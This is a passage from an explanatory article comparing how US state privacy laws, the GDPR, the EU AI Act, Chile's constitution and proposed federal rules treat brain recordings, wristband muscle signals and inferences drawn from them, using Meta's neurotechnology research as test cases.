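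Delaware's governor signed the newest law on 2 September 2026 (Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, 2026). It adds neural data to the sensitive category, along with inferences that a company uses to "reveal or identify" something sensitive (Delaware News, *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*). The official announcement does not specify which parts of the nervous system neural data includes.

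### Three cases

The table compares how the laws treat a volunteer's MEG recording, the muscle signal from a customer's wristband, and a sentence or personal trait that a company infers from either. The entries are for cases where the person lives in the state, the company knows who they are, and no research exemption applies.

| State | MEG recording | Wristband signal | Inferred sentence or trait |
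|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | only if used for identification | only if used for identification | only if used for identification |
| California | yes | probably | probably |
| Montana | yes | doubtful | probably from MEG, doubtful from the wristband |
| Connecticut | yes | probably not | arguable from MEG, probably not from the wristband |
| Delaware | almost certainly | unclear | yes, if used to reveal a sensitive category |
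| Vermont | yes | probably not | arguable from MEG, probably not from the wristband |

The MEG recording is the easy case, since it measures the brain directly. Only Colorado's identification rule gets in the way.

The wristband is harder to classify because it detects pulses in muscle fibres, which are not part of the nervous system. But each pulse follows the firing of a nerve cell, so California's definition probably includes it. Montana's law excludes "downstream" physical effects of neural activity and gives motor activity as an example, so Meta has a good argument that the wristband is exempt there. Meta's own language weakens that argument, because it sells the product as the Neural Band and its researchers described the technology in *Nature* as a "neuromotor interface".

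The natural reading of the Connecticut and Vermont laws is that a device on the wrist does not measure the central nervous system. But a lawyer could argue that the band measures the spinal cord, which is part of that system, from a distance. The motor neurons that control the hand have their cell bodies in the spinal cord, and researchers can work out when those neurons fire from good muscle recordings.

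A court would probably reject that, because it would make the omission of "peripheral" almost irrelevant. Connecticut's legislators also had broader wording available in another bill, *Substitute Bill No. 1356*, which defined neural data as coming from the "central or peripheral" nervous system, but the bill that became law left out "peripheral."

Some muscle signals might still qualify as biometric data. The Vermont Legislature's *House Proposal of Amendment*, the House's version of the privacy act, defines biometric data to include "personally identifying physical movement or patterns". That would help customers if Meta used the band to recognise them, but it would be less useful to those worried about what the signals reveal about their health.

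State laws also differ on inferences, but for a different reason. A sentence that Brain2Qwerty decodes is arguably "information that is generated by measuring" the brain, which would make it neural data, like the recording itself. But the House's version of the Vermont act adds the words "information derived therefrom" to biometric and genetic data and not to neural data. A court could conclude that legislators left derived information out on purpose. The sentence would then still be personal data, but with weaker protection.

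The language model adds a further difficulty because it supplies some of the words in v2's output. A law could not sensibly protect only the words that came from the brain. It would be simpler to treat the whole output as neural data, including its mistakes, because a false sentence attributed to someone's brain could harm them as much as a true one.

An inference can also fall under other rules because of its content. Most of these laws treat health information as sensitive whatever its source. California also treats the contents of private messages as sensitive when the company is not the intended recipient. A message written with the wristband may therefore get more protection as a message than as neural data.

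### Why these laws don't reach the volunteers

Each of the six state laws protects that state's own residents. Someone who took part in an experiment in San Sebastián is not a resident of Vermont or Connecticut, so those states' laws don't cover them, even though Meta is an American company.

Research exemptions would be a second obstacle. Vermont's act does not apply to information from studies that follow the federal rules on human subjects, and it also exempts peer-reviewed research in the public interest. California, Colorado, Connecticut and Delaware have similar exemptions. These are reasonable, since an ethics committee already oversees such studies, but as a result state privacy laws give little protection to the people whose brains companies have recorded.

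Some state privacy laws also leave out workers. Connecticut's law excludes people acting in an employment context, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Connecticut Overhauls Its Data Privacy Act*, and so does Vermont's. An employer who asked staff to wear EEG headsets might avoid both. California's privacy law does cover employees, and CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reported that the state's legislators were considering further rules on neurotechnology at work in August 2026.

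Customers usually can't sue under these laws. In Vermont, for example, only the attorney general can enforce the privacy act, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*. The legislature has said it will consider letting individuals sue if the attorney general doesn't get enough money to enforce the act.

### How the GDPR treats the Spanish recordings

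The GDPR applies to BCBL because BCBL is based in Spain. It also applies to Meta if Meta's European offices handled the recordings, or if Meta and BCBL jointly decided why and how to use them. Neither has published an agreement that would settle this.

The regulation covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Anonymous data is exempt. Data with the names replaced by codes is pseudonymised, and it remains personal data for anyone who can reasonably match the codes to people. Whether someone can reasonably do so depends on the cost, the time and the available technology. Under the regulation, "singling out" a person is one way to identify them.

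A 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made this test depend more on who holds the data. An EU banking agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors and passed coded versions to the accounting firm Deloitte. The court decided that coded data is not automatically personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. The agency still had to treat it as personal data.

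The legal status of the v1 files could therefore depend on who holds them. If BCBL keeps a list that links labels such as S23 to names, the recordings are personal data for BCBL, and publishing them needed a legal basis. The files may be anonymous for a student who downloads them and has nothing to compare them with, but they might not be for a hospital that has named MEG recordings of the same people. Meta's position depends partly on whether it kept the MRI scans or videos.

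This approach is more realistic than a fixed label, but it works poorly for public releases because BCBL cannot know who will download a file or what other recordings they have. The experts' low risk rating for raw MEG supports calling the files anonymous for most users, though the matching studies are a reason for caution.

#### Health data, biometric data or neither

The GDPR gives extra protection to some kinds of personal data, including health and biometric data. Organisations may process these only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent.

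A recording of a healthy person typing isn't obviously health data, but the Court of Justice interprets the sensitive categories broadly. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it ruled that the extra protection applies when data reveals sensitive information, even if the company wasn't looking for that information or the information is wrong. Raw MEG can reveal epileptic activity, so a careful organisation would treat it as health data. This argument has a limit, because almost any video of a person could also reveal an illness to a doctor. The note that S23 has a metallic implant is more clearly health data, provided that someone can identify S23.

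Biometric data gets the extra protection only when an organisation uses it to identify someone uniquely. Training Brain2Qwerty on brain recordings doesn't involve identifying anyone, but matching the same recordings against a database of known people would. A recording's legal category can therefore depend on how it is analysed.

The GDPR makes no distinction between signals from the central and peripheral nervous systems. A European wristband customer's muscle signals would be personal data as long as Meta could link them to the customer's account. Any trait inferred from them would be personal data too, and would get the extra protection if it concerned health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. European law therefore treats the three cases more consistently than any of the American definitions does.

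#### What researchers may do

The GDPR allows organisations to reuse personal data for scientific research even if they collected it for another purpose, and EU or national law can permit research on sensitive data without fresh consent. Researchers must still apply safeguards, such as collecting no more data than they need and pseudonymising it where possible.

The v1 volunteers gave informed consent to take part in the experiment, as research ethics requires, but this is not necessarily consent under the GDPR. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using their data, which may be consent or something else, such as a task in the public interest. If BCBL relied on consent, the volunteers can withdraw it at any time. Their right to have the data erased is weaker, because researchers can refuse if deletion would seriously damage the study.

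These rules suit openly published research such as v1. Applying them would be harder to justify if Meta used research recordings to develop a product. "Scientific research" under the GDPR can include privately funded work, and there is no precise legal line between such research and product development. Serious breaches can bring fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, a more credible threat to Meta than most state penalties.

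### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act regulates both what AI systems do and the data they use. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings it classifies emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it.

Brain2Qwerty v2 produces sentences, so the ban doesn't affect it. The ban mentions only emotions, although the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes systems that infer "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, and someone might describe a typing decoder as inferring what a person intends to type. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, which describes Brain2Qwerty as Meta presents it.

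An office headset that used brain signals to estimate whether employees were bored or frustrated would be a much clearer violation. Employers might legally use one that detected tiredness, because the Act does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions.

The Act also bans AI that uses subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. Its introductory text says "machine-brain interfaces" could make such manipulation easier. The ban is more relevant to TRIBE v2 than to Brain2Qwerty. Using TRIBE v2's predictions to refine an advertisement would almost certainly be legal, because the Act accepts ordinary advertising and the ban requires significant harm. Only something like an advertisement tuned to exploit compulsive gamblers would come close to the ban.

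The EU has no law specifically on neurotechnology. Its official ethics advisers, the Ethics Advice Mechanism, published *Governing neuro-AI* in September 2026, but their advice is not binding.

### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv case

Chile has gone further than the EU or any US state by putting brain data in its constitution. The amendment, published in Diario Oficial (2021), requires science and technology to be developed with respect for people's physical and mental integrity. It also requires legislators to protect brain activity in particular, "así como la información proveniente de ella" (as well as the information that comes from it). This wording seems to include inferences drawn from brain activity, which many of the American definitions don't clearly cover.

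The first major test involved a consumer device, an EEG headset called Insight that Guido Girardi, a doctor and former senator, bought from the San Francisco company Emotiv. He chose the free licence, which did not let him export his own recordings, according to Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Nación's *Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025). Emotiv kept recordings in its cloud even after users deleted their accounts, and its privacy policy let it share Girardi's with others for purposes he had not specifically approved, according to *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), an article in The Transmitter by José M. Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi.

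Girardi complained that Emotiv had violated several constitutional rights, including mental integrity and privacy, according to the Supreme Court of Chile's ruling (2023). Emotiv replied that it anonymised the recordings and could therefore use them for research. But the court held that using a customer's data for research required specific consent, and that accepting a product's general terms was not enough. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset.

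The ruling matters to a company like Meta because the court did not accept anonymisation as a complete defence. The GDPR and most American privacy laws let a company do almost anything with data it has truly anonymised, but a Chilean customer may be entitled to refuse such use beforehand.

But the case has limits as a precedent. Some Chilean lawyers object that the court changed the rules for a whole product through a fast procedure meant to protect one person's rights, without first hearing from the expert regulators. The decision also relied heavily on existing rules about consent to research, so Girardi might have won without the amendment. The case therefore doesn't show that a constitutional right to brain privacy was necessary.

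### UNESCO's recommendation and the MIND Act

UNESCO's member states, meeting in Samarkand in November 2025, adopted the first global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Debnath (2026) discusses it from an Indian perspective in *From Data Privacy To Mental Privacy*. The recommendation emphasises informed consent and warns about neurotechnology at work, where people may feel unable to refuse it. It contains no enforceable prohibitions (Stanford Law School, *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?*, 2026), so a volunteer or customer could not use it to make Meta delete their data, and its influence depends on countries turning it into law.

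The MIND Act (Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act), a proposed American federal law, would not give them that power either. Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced it in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and recommend rules, but would not itself regulate companies. The study would cover data from the central and peripheral nervous systems, as well as data such as eye movements and heart rate that can reveal mental states.

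The bill was still in a Senate committee in January 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *Emerging U.S. Regulation of Neural Data*, and Congress has not passed it since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but for now the states will continue to set most of the rules.

### Does brain data need rules of its own?

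Supporters of special rules argue that brain data differs from other personal information because people cannot control what it contains. Someone wearing a headset, unlike someone writing a post, gives away a signal without knowing its contents. The Colorado Sun (2025) quotes Cathy Kipp, the legislator who sponsored Colorado's law, asking about data collected today: "what can you read from it five years from now"? Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, in *Mental privacy*, argue that neurotechnology is eroding the boundary between mental activity and data, and that existing law did not anticipate this.

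These are good reasons to protect recordings from the moment they are collected, but weaker reasons to create a separate legal category for brain data. Genetic data can also reveal more in the future than it does today, and a person's search history may already reveal more about their thoughts than an EEG headset can.

Daniel Solove, a specialist in privacy law, makes a broader version of this objection in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), where he considers protection for neural data necessary but "far from sufficient". He criticises definitions that leave out the peripheral nervous system, but argues that even a perfect definition would miss the many other kinds of data that reveal mental activity. If Meta inferred that one person was depressed from their wristband signals, and that another was depressed from what they watched on Instagram, the harm to both would be similar, but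 a law about neural data would help only the first person.

Muñoz proposes regulating brain data by how organisations use it rather than where it comes from. This would avoid arguments about whether a muscle pulse belongs to the nervous system, and could spare basic researchers from following a different definition in each state. An older legal article, *Neuroscience, Mental Privacy, and the Law*, similarly distinguishes between how someone collects brain data and what they infer from it, and treats misuse as the greater danger.

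The three cases mostly support this view. State laws treat the wristband differently because of anatomy, which has little to do with what a customer would want to keep private. But a rule about use can also fail if it picks the wrong use, as Colorado's does. It focuses on identification, which is only one of the things people fear and probably not the main one.

Rules about how companies use brain data are hard to enforce, however, because a regulator can see that a company sells a brain-reading headset but can't easily see what it does with the data afterwards. Facebook's users had no way of knowing that the phone numbers they gave for security were also used for advertising. Rules about collection are easier to enforce, and they protect people before anyone has misused their data. Requiring consent alone is not enough, because, as Stanford Law School points out, people may not understand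 or control what a system will infer about their mental states.

A better law would combine the two approaches, requiring consent and strict limits for raw signals from the brain, nerves or muscles, and restricting harmful inferences whatever data they came from. Delaware's new law comes closest. It names neural data and also covers inferences, but only those that reveal something in a listed category, such as health or immigration status. It would not cover a guess that someone wants a new car, the kind of inference an advertising company would find most valuable.

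States may eventually adopt a common law on brain privacy. A Uniform Law Commission committee is studying how states should regulate it, according to Recorded Future News' *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*. Nita Farahany, a law professor who has written a book on the subject, chairs the committee. The commission drafts model laws, but each state decides whether to adopt them.
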